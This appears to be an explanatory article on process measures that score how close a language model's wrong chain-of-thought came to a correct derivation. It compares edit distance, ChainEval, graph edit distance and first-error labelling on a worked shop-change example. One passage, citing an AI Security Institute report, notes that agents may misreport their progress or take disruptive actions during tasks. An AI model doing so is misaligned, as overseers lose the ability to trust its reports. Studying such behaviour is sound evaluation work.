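# Measuring how close a model's reasoning came to a correct derivation when its final answer is wrong

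## What does it mean for wrong reasoning to be close to right?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage, and it answers questions the same way. On a problem with several parts, such as an arithmetic word problem, current models usually write out intermediate work before giving an answer. Researchers usually score only the answer, so a model that misunderstood the problem and a model that made one subtraction error on the last line both get zero. To tell such failures apart, researchers have proposed *process measures*, which are scores based on the model's reasoning or actions rather than on the final answer alone. Many are meant to measure how close a failed attempt came to a correct one.

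The intermediate work is usually called *chain of thought*. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defined it as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer", and reported that sufficiently large models would produce one after seeing a few worked examples. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes it more cautiously as streams of synthetic text that a model emits before it arrives at an answer, which leaves open whether the text had anything to do with how the model got there.

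In *RECEVAL*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) represent a reasoning chain as a sequence of n steps that ends in a predicted answer. The evaluator has to decide where one step stops and the next begins. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) list the common rules, which are to split the chain at each sentence, split it at each blank line, or have another model split it. They warn that models lay out their work differently depending on their training, so the resulting steps vary in size. Any score that counts steps therefore depends on how the evaluator splits the chain. For example, "Four pens cost £12 and six notebooks cost £30, which makes £42" is one step if the evaluator splits by sentence and three if the evaluator splits by calculation.

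A *reference solution* is a derivation that the evaluator accepts as correct and can compare with a model's reasoning. *Outcome accuracy* is the share of tasks on which the final answer is right. A benchmark can include reference solutions and still be scored only on outcome accuracy. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems with worked solutions, partly to diagnose where models fail. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, describes those solutions as taking two to eight calculations, but it scores models only on whether the final answer matches exactly.

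### Four wrong answers to one problem

A customer buys 4 pens at £3 each and 6 notebooks at £5 each. The shop takes 10% off the total, and the customer pays with a £50 note. How much change is due?

The reference solution has six steps, one per calculation. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 and the notebooks 6 × 5 = 30, so the total is 42. The discount is 4.20, the amount to pay is 37.80, and the change is 50 − 37.80 = 12.20. Here are four chains that get it wrong.

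| Chain | Values, in order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 12, 30, 42, 4.20, 37.80, 12.20 | |
| A | 12, 30, 42, 4.20, 37.80, 13.20 | Slips in the last subtraction |
| B | 14, 30, 44, 4.40, 39.60, 10.40 | Starts with 4 × 3 = 14, then calculates correctly from there |
| C | 12, 30, 42, 8 | Forgets the discount |
| D | 2.70, 4.50, 10.80, 27.00, 37.80, 13.20 | Discounts each unit price first, then slips in the last subtraction |

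Outcome accuracy is zero for all four. The size of the error in the answer doesn't help much either, because A and D are both off by £1 but have nothing in common up to the fifth value.

Chain C is a difficult case because every equation in it is true, including 50 − 42 = 8. A program that rechecks the arithmetic will find no error, since C's mistake is leaving out a calculation. Such failures can be common. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) ran LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on GSM8K and parsed the equations in its chains. In 67.1% of the wrong chains, every stated equation was correct. The two largest classes of failure were a wrong plan carried out correctly and a misread question solved correctly.

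Chain D raises a different problem. Taking 10% off each price gives the same total as taking 10% off at the end, so its method is sound and it reaches the right amount to pay, but it doesn't look like the reference. Prasad and colleagues argue for avoiding reference solutions altogether, partly because the correct chain may not be unique and partly because writing them out takes people a lot of time and money.

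Real chains are also far longer than these. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a user who inspected a 97-step chain with a visual tool. The tool marked the final step as "polluted" by earlier errors. The user traced the problem to a subtraction in which the model needed to borrow one from the thousands digit but never reduced that digit. After an error, the model often expressed doubt and tried a local correction, which makes it hard to identify the one mistake that mattered.

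### Why anyone wants the measurement

The most obvious reason to measure closeness is to diagnose errors. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that final-answer accuracy is little help in debugging the process behind an individual solution. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that measure can hide. It uses code to generate exam-style engineering problems together with every intermediate quantity of the solution, which it calls *milestones*. Among the four least accurate of the eleven models tested, responses with wrong final answers still contained between 46% and 59% of the milestones, while coincidental matches would account for at most 17.5%. Up to a quarter of those responses contained every milestone.

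Domain experts then read 137 wrong answers from four models and attributed most of them to calculation slips. Hegde found nearly the reverse, but the models and problems differ so much that the two findings don't conflict. Whether a model's errors are slips or conceptual mistakes also seems to affect which remedy helps. GPT-5.4 mini, which mostly made slips, gained 0.118 in accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) when Gull and colleagues ran it with reasoning at medium effort. When they supplied the governing equations instead, only gpt-oss-20b, which made the most conceptual errors, improved clearly. Each half of this pattern rests on only one or two models, so the evidence is tentative.

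Another reason to measure closeness is to forecast what models will be able to do. Two models that each solve 0 out of 50 tasks get the same score, even if one usually falls a single line short. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, complained in an early 2025 call for proposals that capability evaluations showed what models can do now more than what they will do next. It hoped that new tests would, among other things, replace pass-or-fail grading with fine-grained, ideally continuous, scores. The hope is that partial scores will start to climb before the first successes appear, though nothing in the definition of a partial score guarantees this.

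The same concern applies to safety margins, where more is at stake. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out levels of capability at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections, for instance by helping with a cyberattack. Google commits to assessing how close a model is to those levels, and sets alert thresholds meant to be reached early enough to leave a "safety buffer". The framework does not tie proximity to any process measure, and a near miss on one test task is not the same as nearness to a dangerous capability. But a model with a pass rate of zero may be hopeless at the task or one slip away from succeeding, and a safety team would like to know which. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that models with similar pass rates may behave quite differently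 during a task, and one may be more prone to disruptive actions or to misreporting its progress.

### What "close" can mean

The four chains suggest that closeness is more than one property, though all of these uses depend on it being only one. The table below gives three simple counts for each chain.

| Chain | Reference values it states | Correct steps before the first error | Repairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
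| A | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 |
| B | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 |
| C | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| D | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 |

If "close" means *few differences from the reference*, A ranks first, C ranks second, and B and D tie for last because each states only one value that the reference also contains. Gull and colleagues score milestones in roughly this way, and they acknowledge a drawback, which is that a valid route gets no credit for a milestone it bypasses. Chain D loses almost all of its credit for this reason.

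Closeness could instead mean *a late first error*, where the first error is the earliest step that is false or does not follow from the steps before it. A grading prompt printed in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression* (2025) scores this as (k − 1)/T, where k is the position of the first error and T is the number of steps. Chain D rises from joint last to joint first, tied with Chain A at 5/6. Chain B scores 0, and Chain C scores 3/4 if we place its omission at the step where the discount should already have been subtracted.

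A score of zero looks harsh for B, which did five of its six calculations correctly. But evaluators disagree about whether all five of those steps count as correct. *CAPO* (2025) instructs a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's output, not to mark a step wrong merely because it uses a conclusion from an earlier mistake. Under that rule, B has one wrong step. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) instead counts any step that carries an error forward as incorrect, so B has five wrong steps and only the price of the notebooks is correct. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) argues that the first wrong step is easy to establish but correctness after it has no clear definition, because a solver can follow the right process with the wrong numbers, or follow a wrong process and happen to get the right numbers.

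A third reading is *few repairs needed*. All four chains tie on this reading because each needs one correction: a subtraction redone in A and D, a multiplication redone in B, and the discount included in C. But the tie depends on what happens after the correction. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure in which a judge keeps the valid beginning of the chain and corrects one complete logical step, and the original model then rewrites the rest. Under this procedure, chain B needs one repair. *RESCUE* (2026) contains a prompt for a minimally corrected version of the whole text, which leaves every valid step alone and changes only what is necessary. In B, that means changing five of the six numbers. Some failures have no repair count, because the procedure in *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* returns no repair when the model's route cannot be preserved.

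A count of repairs also doesn't measure whether the model could make them. A wrong subtraction is easy to fix on a second look. Repairing chain C requires noticing that it left out a condition in the problem, and a model that overlooked the condition once may well do so again. In Hegde's experiment, a second attempt repaired only 12.3% of the wrong chains that the system had flagged for a retry. According to Hegde, the rate was low because most of the failures had no correct beginning worth keeping.

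The last reading is *a good chance of success from where the chain stood*. Lee and Hockenmaier note that researchers judge a step's usefulness either by its progress along a known solution or by the probability of reaching the right answer from that step onwards. Estimating the probability requires no reference solution, only the correct answer and a model that can continue the chain many times. Here, *success potential* means the probability that a given model reaches the correct answer when it continues from a given partial chain.

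If we cut chain A after 37.80, only one subtraction remains, and almost any current model will get it right nearly every time. If we cut chain B after its first step, success depends on whether the model checks what it has already written. A model that never does will reach 10.40 on every attempt, so the success potential is close to zero even though the error is easy to fix. Chain C contains no mistake up to 42, and the model may or may not go on to apply the discount. Success potential therefore depends on both the chain and the model, and a model that checks its work more often would give a different number for the same text.

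### Distance in the mathematical sense

Writers on this subject often speak of the "distance" between a chain and a correct solution. In mathematics the word has an exact meaning. A distance, or *metric*, is a rule d that assigns a number, never negative, to every pair of items, and that meets three conditions for any items x, y and z:

- d(x, y) = 0 when x and y are the same item, and only then.
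- d(x, y) = d(y, x), so the direction of measurement makes no difference (symmetry).
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour through a third item is never shorter than the direct way (the triangle inequality).

Counting the positions at which two lists of six values differ is a simple rule that meets all three. The reference and A differ in one position, A and D in four, and the reference and D in five. Going from the reference to D through A gives 1 + 4 = 5, which is no shorter than the direct distance.

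Most of the proposed scores are not distances in this sense. The share of matching values is not symmetric, because chain C contains half of the reference's values (three of six), while the reference contains three quarters of C's (three of four). A score based on the first error fails the condition that only identical chains are at distance zero. If the last line of D is corrected to 12.20, the chain has no errors and gets the same perfect score as the reference, although the two differ in four of six values. Success potential takes one partial chain and one model and returns a probability, so it does not compare two chains.

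Failing these conditions is not always a fault, since an examiner wants two different correct solutions to get the same mark. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. It satisfies all three conditions when every change counts equally, and unlike the count of positions, it can handle a chain as short as C. A is one edit from the reference, C is three edits away, and the corrected version of D, which contains no errors, is four edits away.

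## How can a chain be compared with a reference solution?

Measured by edit distance over exact values, chains B and D are both five edits from the reference, so a chain with a sound method and one slip in the last line scores as badly as one that went wrong at the start.

The steps in real chains are sentences, and two people rarely word the same step alike, so an evaluator needs a rule for deciding when two sentences express the same step.

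### Comparing the wording of steps

One such rule uses *sentence embeddings*. An embedding model turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow, and its training makes sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so it can serve as a measure of similarity. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, applied this idea to chains of thought. For each step hᵢ of the model's chain, they find the most similar step rⱼ in the reference and rescale the cosine to run from 0 to 1:

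align(hᵢ) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, rⱼ)] / 2

Their *reasoning alignment* score is the average of this quantity over all the steps of the model's chain.

The formula gives 0.5 even to two sentences whose embeddings are at right angles, so scores bunch together in the upper half of the range. The search for the closest step ignores order, so shuffling a chain's steps doesn't change its score. Omissions also lower the score very little. Chain C forgets the discount, but its first three steps have exact counterparts in the reference, and its last step, "50 − 42 = 8", reads much like "50 − 37.80 = 12.20". ROSCOE has a separate score for missing steps, which compares each reference step with the model's chain and reports the one with the worst match.

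Wrong numbers are a more serious problem. "The change is 50 − 37.80 = 12.20" and "The change is 50 − 37.80 = 13.20" differ by a single character, and a general-purpose embedding model will usually give them nearly identical embeddings. Golovneva and colleagues have some evidence on this from a test with deliberately damaged chains. One of their datasets, ASDIV, consists of one-step arithmetic problems, and they damaged the arithmetic. They measured detection with *Somers' D*, which here is the chance that a score ranks a sound chain above a damaged one, minus the chance of the reverse. Random guessing would get 0 and perfect detection would get 1. With two ordinary embedding models, the best alignment scores reached a Somers' D of only 0.198 and 0.515. After further training on examples that included the same kinds of damage, it rose to 0.879.

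This experiment compared each equation with the text of the problem, not with a reference solution, but the weakness lies in the embeddings, which a comparison with a reference also uses. The ordinary embeddings did far better on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, scoring about 0.94. However, the published figures are for the kind of damage that was easiest to detect, which may not have been a wrong number. No single threshold worked for every dataset. A threshold of about 0.95 picked out repeated steps in one dataset but would have flagged nearly every sound chain in another.

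### Comparing the pattern of inferences

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, take a less direct route. Their *Alignment Score* uses a natural language inference model, which reads two statements and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For every pair of statements within a chain, compute the entropy of the three probabilities, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. This is 0 when the inference model is certain and about 1.58 when it finds all three relations equally likely.
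2. Divide the entropies by their sum, so that they form a distribution p. Do the same for the reference chain to get p_ref.
3. Measure how far apart the two distributions are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D = ½ KL(p_ref ‖ m) + ½ KL(p ‖ m), where m is the average of p and p_ref and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another.
4. The score is 100 × (1 − D).

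This procedure compares where the uncertain inferences fall in the model's chain and in the reference, but it doesn't compare the steps themselves. Entropy also doesn't depend on which relation the inference model rates as most likely. If the inference model assigns a 98% probability to one step entailing the next and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.16. It would be the same if the 98% were assigned to a contradiction.

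Wang and colleagues also take their reference from a different question. They put a worked example of that question into the prompt, tell the model to solve the new problem in the same style and with exactly the same number of steps, and use the example's chain as the reference. In their illustration, they score an explanation of why ice floats against a chain about lightning and thunder. A high score therefore means that the model imitated the example's structure, and doesn't measure how close the model came to solving the new problem.

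The experiments covered 1,024 multiple-choice science questions and eight models, with reference chains of one to four inferential links, or *hops*. The models' average Alignment Scores correlated strongly with their results on three well-known benchmarks, at 0.83 to 0.88. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because the scores hardly vary between models. At three hops, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 74.6% of questions correctly and scored 78.5, while GPT-4o answered 92.7% correctly and scored 78.8. Falcon-7B answered only 23.0% correctly but still scored 73.4. In a further test of Qwen3-4B, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, the scores differed by at most 0.2 points, although accuracy ranged from 89% to 96%.

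Wang and colleagues also sampled several chains for each question and kept the one with the highest Alignment Score. Compared with a majority vote over the answers, this selection method raised the score by 8.0 points on average and accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. So chains can score much higher on this measure while their answers are hardly more accurate.

The reported scores peak at two hops for seven of the eight models. This peak is hard to interpret because scores at different depths mostly differ by a few points, while the standard deviations are 10 points or more. The one-hop scores also don't fit the published formula. A one-hop chain has only one pair of statements, and so only one entropy. Dividing that entropy by itself gives 1 for both chains, so every one-hop chain should score 100, but the reported averages are between 75 and 82.

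An earlier version of the work tried to explain low scores by sorting failures into types. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Consistency*, defined four:

- *Logical disconnection*: the last step contradicts the conclusion.
- *Thematic shift*: two neighbouring steps have dissimilar embeddings.
- *Redundant reasoning*: a step repeats the one before it.
- *Causal reversal*: the conclusion entails the last step, which they take as a sign that the model confused cause and effect.

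In a linear fit, redundancy had the largest effect on the score (weight 1.50), followed by thematic shift (0.76), disconnection (0.23) and reversal (0.11). The 2026 version keeps only thematic shift and redundancy. None of the four types covers a false statement or a wrong calculation, so chain A could pass all four checks. It is also doubtful that thematic shift is an error, since its rate at three hops was 72% for GPT-4 and 2% for the far weaker GPT-Neo-2.7B.

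### Requiring the values to agree

A simpler remedy for the problem of wrong numbers is to check them. Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025), in *FinChain*, built a set of finance problems from code templates that compute every intermediate value along with the answer. Their measure, *ChainEval*, scores a pair of steps by the similarity of their wording, but only if their values agree:

score(i, j) = cos(rᵢ, hⱼ) × 1 if |bⱼ − aᵢ| / |aᵢ| ≤ 0.05, and 0 otherwise

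Here aᵢ is the value of the reference step and bⱼ is the value of the model's step. Xie and colleagues take the 5% tolerance from auditing, where smaller deviations usually count as immaterial.

They then line up the two lists with *dynamic time warping*. This method pairs the steps from first to last and never goes backwards, but it allows one step to pair with several neighbours. Among all the pairings that obey these rules, it picks the one with the lowest total cost. A chain that writes "the total is 42" twice loses nothing, because both lines can pair with the same reference step, whereas edit distance would charge for one deletion. (It also means that two different chains can be at distance zero, so time warping does not give a metric.) The final score combines the alignment with a small bonus for the right answer:

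ChainEval = 0.9 × (1 − total cost / number of pairs) + 0.1 × (1 if the final answer is within 5%, otherwise 0)

To apply this to the shop problem, suppose that the penalty for a pair of steps is 1 minus its score, and that the wording matches perfectly whenever the values do. Chain A then has six pairs, of which only the last has a nonzero penalty, so the chain gets 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75. The table gives the results for all four chains and for the corrected version of D, which contains no errors. It also shows how many edits separate each chain from the reference when values within a given tolerance count as equal.

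| Chain | Edits, exact values | Edits, 5% tolerance | Edits, 15% tolerance | ChainEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.45 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.15 |
| D, corrected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.40 |

The tolerance helps chain B, since its later values are only 4.8% too high until the last line. This is luck, because if the customer had bought one notebook instead of six, the same mistake would have made the total 12% too high, and B would have lost credit for three more steps without reasoning any worse. The last row is more worrying, because a correct derivation by another method gets 0.40, which is less than B or C, and both of those are wrong.

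Something similar may be happening in the published results. GPT-5 got 82% of final answers right and had a ChainEval score of 66.6 out of 100. The bonus accounts for about 8 of those points, so its steps scored roughly 65 out of 100 for matching the references. Xie and colleagues suggest that correct answers need not come with faithful reasoning. Much of the missing third may also be sound work that the model worded or split differently, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

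Formatting also affects the score, because the program finds steps by looking for labels such as "Step 1:". Xie and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, which might explain why WizardMath got 41% of its answers right but scored 24, while LLaMA-3.1 got 33% right and scored 54.

To check the measure, Xie and colleagues had financial experts rate 100 responses from five models for reasoning quality and answer accuracy. The version of ChainEval they adopted agreed best with the ratings of reasoning, and they had chosen the 0.1 weight on the final answer to maximise agreement with human judgement. However, the experts' two ratings correlated at above 0.94, which means that few responses combined good reasoning with a wrong answer or the reverse. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether ChainEval can rank responses with wrong answers.

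### What a looser tolerance does

*RusFinChain* (Arabov, 2026) is a Russian-language benchmark built on the same plan. It raises the tolerance for intermediate steps to 15%, on the grounds that small deviations accumulate, but keeps the tolerance for the final answer at 5%. Arabov tested eight small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main step score was an F1, which combines the share of the model's steps that match the reference with the share of the reference's steps that the model matched. It averaged 0.65, but only 29% of final answers were right. Arabov calls this a reasoning gap and concludes that the models can set out the right procedure but fail to carry out the calculation.

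Part of the gap comes from the tolerances. At a 15% tolerance, all six values of chain A match the reference, including the wrong final one, so A would get a perfect step score and still fail on its answer. B would match five of six. D would match four values in order instead of one, whether or not its method is valid, because the shop's discount happens to be 10%, which puts D's discounted prices of 10.80 and 27.00 within 15% of the undiscounted 12 and 30.

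Arabov's sample failures raise further doubts. The model gave a real return of 7.78% in one, where the reference has 7.44%, and a tax bill of 25,705 roubles in another, where the reference has 25,805.26. Both answers are within 5% of the reference but are listed as wrong. A third response, at least in its abridged form, only listed what to calculate and gave no final figure, but still had a step score of 0.70. References can be wrong too. The paper's worked example gives the value of an investment as 58,123.45 roubles, but its formula comes to 58,011.08.

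To avoid the sudden drop at a fixed tolerance, Arabov also tried a score that declines smoothly with the relative error δ, as exp(−δ² / 2σ²) with σ = 0.15. Chain A's wrong last line would keep 0.88 of its credit. This version takes the best match for each step regardless of order, so it can credit a step the chain never reached. Chain C never reaches the correct change of 12.20, but the 12 in its first line would score 0.99 for the missing final step on value alone, and only the difference in wording would lower that score.

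Scores that decline smoothly correlated better with right answers, at 0.47 to 0.48, than the F1 with a fixed tolerance, at 0.39. Arabov takes this as a sign of better diagnosis, but it is weak evidence that these scores are better at telling wrong answers apart. A score that only recorded whether the answer was right would correlate perfectly and still give every wrong answer the same mark.

### Reasoning as a graph

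A list puts steps in an order that may not matter. If the notebooks' price comes before the pens' price in a chain but after it in the reference, the edit distance is 2, although the reasoning is identical. A graph avoids this by making each statement a node and drawing an arrow from every premise to the conclusion that uses it. The prices of the pens and the notebooks both point to the total, whichever the model wrote first.

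Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *STREET*, collected such graphs for science questions, school mathematics, logic puzzles from law-school entrance tests and problems about tracking changes to a set of objects. Expert annotators drew many of the arrows by hand. To compare a model's graph with the reference, they use *graph edit distance*, which counts edits to nodes and arrows instead of edits to a list of steps:

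similarity = 1 − δ(G_model, G_ref) / max(N_model + E_model, N_ref + E_ref)

In this formula, δ is the graph edit distance, N is the number of nodes, and E is the number of arrows. Two nodes match if their texts are similar enough.

The similarity is also 0 whenever the final answer is wrong, whatever the graph contains. This may make sense for a benchmark meant to reward correct answers with correct explanations, but it discards the cases of interest here and makes the averages hard to interpret. GPT-3, for example, had similar averages on GSM8K (16.0 out of 100) and on the science questions (15.1), but its behaviour on the two was very different. It answered 34.8% of the GSM8K questions correctly, so about 65% of its graphs got zero automatically and the rest must have averaged around 46. It answered 72.9% of the science questions correctly, so its graphs for right answers averaged only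 about 21.

The formula works without that rule. If we count only the calculations in the shop problem and the arrows between them, the reference has six nodes and six arrows. Chain A needs one substitution and scores 1 − 1/12 = 0.92. Chain B needs five and scores 0.58, C scores 0.50 and D scores 0.33. The corrected D scores 0.42, so a valid alternative again scores lower than two wrong chains.

The graph contains some information that the lists lack. A and B have the same arrows as the reference, because each combines the right quantities in the right way and only the numbers are wrong. C and D have different arrows. Comparing arrows and values separately would therefore distinguish calculation errors from departures in method, which is much of what someone debugging a model wants to know. It still wouldn't show that D's departure is harmless and C's is the mistake.

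Comparing graphs can take far more computation than comparing lists. A computer can find the edit distance between two lists by filling in a table with one cell for each pair of steps, so two 97-step chains need about 9,400 cells. For two graphs, it has to work out which node corresponds to which. Six nodes can pair off with six others in 720 ways, and twenty with twenty in more than two billion billion. Some algorithms avoid trying every pairing, but no known method is fast in every case. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use an approximation from a standard software library, so some of the reported distances may be larger than the true ones.

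Comparing a chain with a reference is easier when each solution is a single path. A *knowledge graph* is a database that stores facts as links between things, and many questions can be answered by following a few links. To find the country in which a film's director was born, the reference path might be *directed by*, *born in*, *located in*. If a model instead followed *directed by*, *lives in*, *located in*, its path differs by one substitution, so ordinary edit distance is enough to compare the two. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that connects the steps of a chain to such a graph. Comparing paths this way only suits questions that are answered by looking up facts, and, as with other comparisons to a single reference, it can penalize a valid path that differs from the reference.

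### Graphs without a reference

These measures are easy to confuse with others that also turn chains into graphs but don't compare the graphs with anything outside the model. In *DAG-MATH*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) ask a model to write each step with its conclusion, its justification and a list of the earlier steps it relies on. This gives a directed acyclic graph, meaning one whose arrows never form a loop. They call the graph *logically closed* if every node except the final answer has an arrow leading out of it, so the chain has no unused steps. Their *perfect reasoning rate* is the share of attempts that are logically closed and reach the right answer.

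A model's perfect reasoning rate can be much lower than its accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 52.4% of problems correctly without extended thinking, but its perfect reasoning rate was 17.0%. With extended thinking, the figures were 64.0% and 35.9%. According to Zhang and colleagues, models often reach correct answers by exploring several branches and leaving some unfinished.

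For wrong answers, though, the rate is zero by definition. We can still test a wrong chain for closure, but the test doesn't separate our four. All four are logically closed because every calculation in them feeds into a later one. C never mentions the discount, so the test doesn't count the discount as an unused premise.

Zhang and colleagues have 2,894 correct graphs, generated by two strong models. Human reviewers checked 50 of them and found 49 to be sound. Zhang and colleagues use the graphs as examples in prompts and to study how the shape of a solution changes with difficulty, but they don't score a model by how close its graphs come to the correct ones. They found that graphs ending in wrong answers tend to be larger and sparser, with more branching, much like the graphs of harder problems. This may help to recognise when a problem is too hard for a model, but it doesn't show how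 much of a particular solution is right.

An evaluator could also sample many chains from one model and measure the distances between their graphs. Small distances would show that the model reasons consistently. But a model that always writes 4 × 3 = 14 would produce copies of chain B, which are at distance zero from each other but five edits from the reference.

### When there is more than one right derivation

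The corrected version of D has scored poorly on every comparison so far, which illustrates the main objection to comparing chains with a reference. A reference is one of several correct solutions, so a chain can differ from it because it contains errors or because it takes a different valid route. Prasad and colleagues gave this as a reason not to use references.

The usual reply is to write several references and score a chain against the nearest one. Suppose we add D's method to the shop problem as a second reference, with the values 2.70, 4.50, 10.80, 27.00, 37.80 and 12.20. D is then one edit away, the same as A, and its corrected version is at distance zero, as we would want.

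A third reference solution subtracts the full price from £50 and then adds back the discount, with the values 12, 30, 42, 8, 4.20 and 12.20. Chain C's values are the first four of these, so it is now two edits from a correct derivation instead of three. C's last line was wrong when compared with the first reference, but here all of its lines are right and it stopped too early. Either description could be correct, because the four values don't show which method the model was using.

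*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces STEPSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics whose solutions combine text with diagrams. Experts wrote or checked the reference solutions and kept an alternative only if it took a substantially different route. One part of a chain's score comes from aligning its steps, in order, with those of a reference. The other comes from a judge model, which assesses how much of the reference's key content the whole chain covers. If a problem has several references, the highest score counts.

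One of the problems asks for the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. The first reference solution calculates each mass's contribution separately, and the second uses the inertia tensor, a table of numbers describing how mass is spread around the point. GPT-5.4, paired with an image generator, came closest to the first solution and scored 0.6453. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the second and scored 0.7009. Both had the right answer. Qwen3.5-122B partly followed the second method but did not fully recover one component of the result, and scored 0.3635.

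The scores rank the answers sensibly, and a single reference would probably have treated one of the two correct solutions unfairly. But two fully correct answers lost about a third of the marks even against the nearest reference, so a score of 0.65 can't mean that a third of the reasoning was wrong. The paper links the third model's low score to a zero for the final answer as well as to the missing component, so that score doesn't measure reasoning alone.

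A reference also fixes the form of a solution. In STEPSTEM, nearly half of the reference steps are images, and a model that writes only text gets nothing for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which writes only text, averaged 42.9 out of 100 when it answered correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged 64.7 when it answered incorrectly, because it can draw. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of the problems with written answers, which suggests that the diagrams weren't necessary to the reasoning and that the difference in scores is unfair. These scores can be compared, at most, between models of the same type.

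Producing multiple references also takes a lot of work, and most problems have only one. Of the 283 problems, 72 have a second solution and 14 of those have a third. Only one of the 30 mathematics problems has a second, but this doesn't show that mathematics has few alternative solutions, because the experts dropped many mathematics problems that needed no diagram. For problems with one reference, the earlier objection still applies in full. A chain can also begin with one method and finish with another, and be correct throughout without being close to any single reference.

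When a chain's score is the best it gets against any reference, an extra reference can raise that score but never lower it, whether the chain is right or wrong. Adding the third reference, for example, improved chain C's score by one edit. If one problem has three references and another has one, a higher score on the first may only reflect the extra chances to match.

Adding more correct solutions to the reference list does not help chain B. It remains five edits from the nearest of our three references because none of them contains 4 × 3 = 14 or anything that follows from it. Recomputing the reference from the point of the error would fix this. Templates such as those of Xie and colleagues are executable programs, so an evaluator could in principle set the price of the pens to 14 and run the rest. The output would be 30, 44, 4.40, 39.60 and 10.40, exactly what B wrote, and only one mistake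 would be counted against B. ChainEval instead compares every step with the original values. Recomputing also requires knowing where the first mistake is, so the evaluator has to judge the steps themselves.

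## How far did the reasoning get before its first error?

A grader can, in principle, find the first error without a reference solution. The grader reads the chain from the top, checks each step against the problem and the earlier steps, and stops at the first one that fails. The grader doesn't penalize Chain D for its unusual method, because its first five steps are all sound.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, define the first error as the earliest step that states something false about the problem, the physics or mathematics involved, or what the chain has already worked out. A plausible claim without a proof is not an error. Neither is trying an approach and dropping it after finding it inadequate, though any false statement made along the way still counts. By this definition, chain C's first error is its fourth step, which correctly calculates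 50 − 42 = 8 but wrongly gives £8 as the change due.

### Why graders stop at the first error

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. For nearly all of the data, the labellers stopped at the first step they judged wrong. Lightman and colleagues chose this stopping point because they wanted to compare this model with one trained only on whether the final answer was right, and labels beyond the first mistake would have given the process reward model a bigger advantage. Stopping early also kept the labelling effort similar for the two models, since a person who has no answer to check against must find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

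It is also unclear what counts as a correct step once an earlier step has gone wrong. In chain B, 14 + 30 = 44 is true, but the goods don't cost £44. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for labelling only the earliest error.

Graders who label the steps after the first error disagree about how to treat an error that is carried forward. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built on recent Olympiad problems, counts every step derived from a mistake as wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it relies on the earlier error and as right if it retracts that error. B's first error is in its first line under all of these rules, and the measure is appealing mainly because its result doesn't depend on which rule is used.

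Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid the question by labelling *prefixes* instead of steps. A prefix is the chain up to and including a given step, and its label y is 1 if it contains an error anywhere and 0 if it doesn't. Adding more steps can't remove an error that is already there, so

y(first t + 1 steps) ≥ y(first t steps)

and the labels can change only once, from 0 to 1. Chain A gets 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Chain B gets six 1s, and so would a chain that was nonsense from beginning to end. The labels are now well defined, but they contain no information about anything after the first error.

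### ProcessBench

ProcessBench is the standard test of whether a model can find the first error in a solution. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba built it from 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to mathematics problems ranging from GSM8K to Olympiad level. The models divided their work into paragraphs very unevenly, so Zheng and colleagues had another model redraw the breaks to make each paragraph one complete logical step.

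Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the earliest error in each solution. Three annotators read each solution at first, and up to two more joined until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which three annotators never agreed, so the labels are clean partly because the hardest cases were left out. Even among the remaining flawed solutions, the first three annotators agreed on only 67% for GSM8K and 48% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

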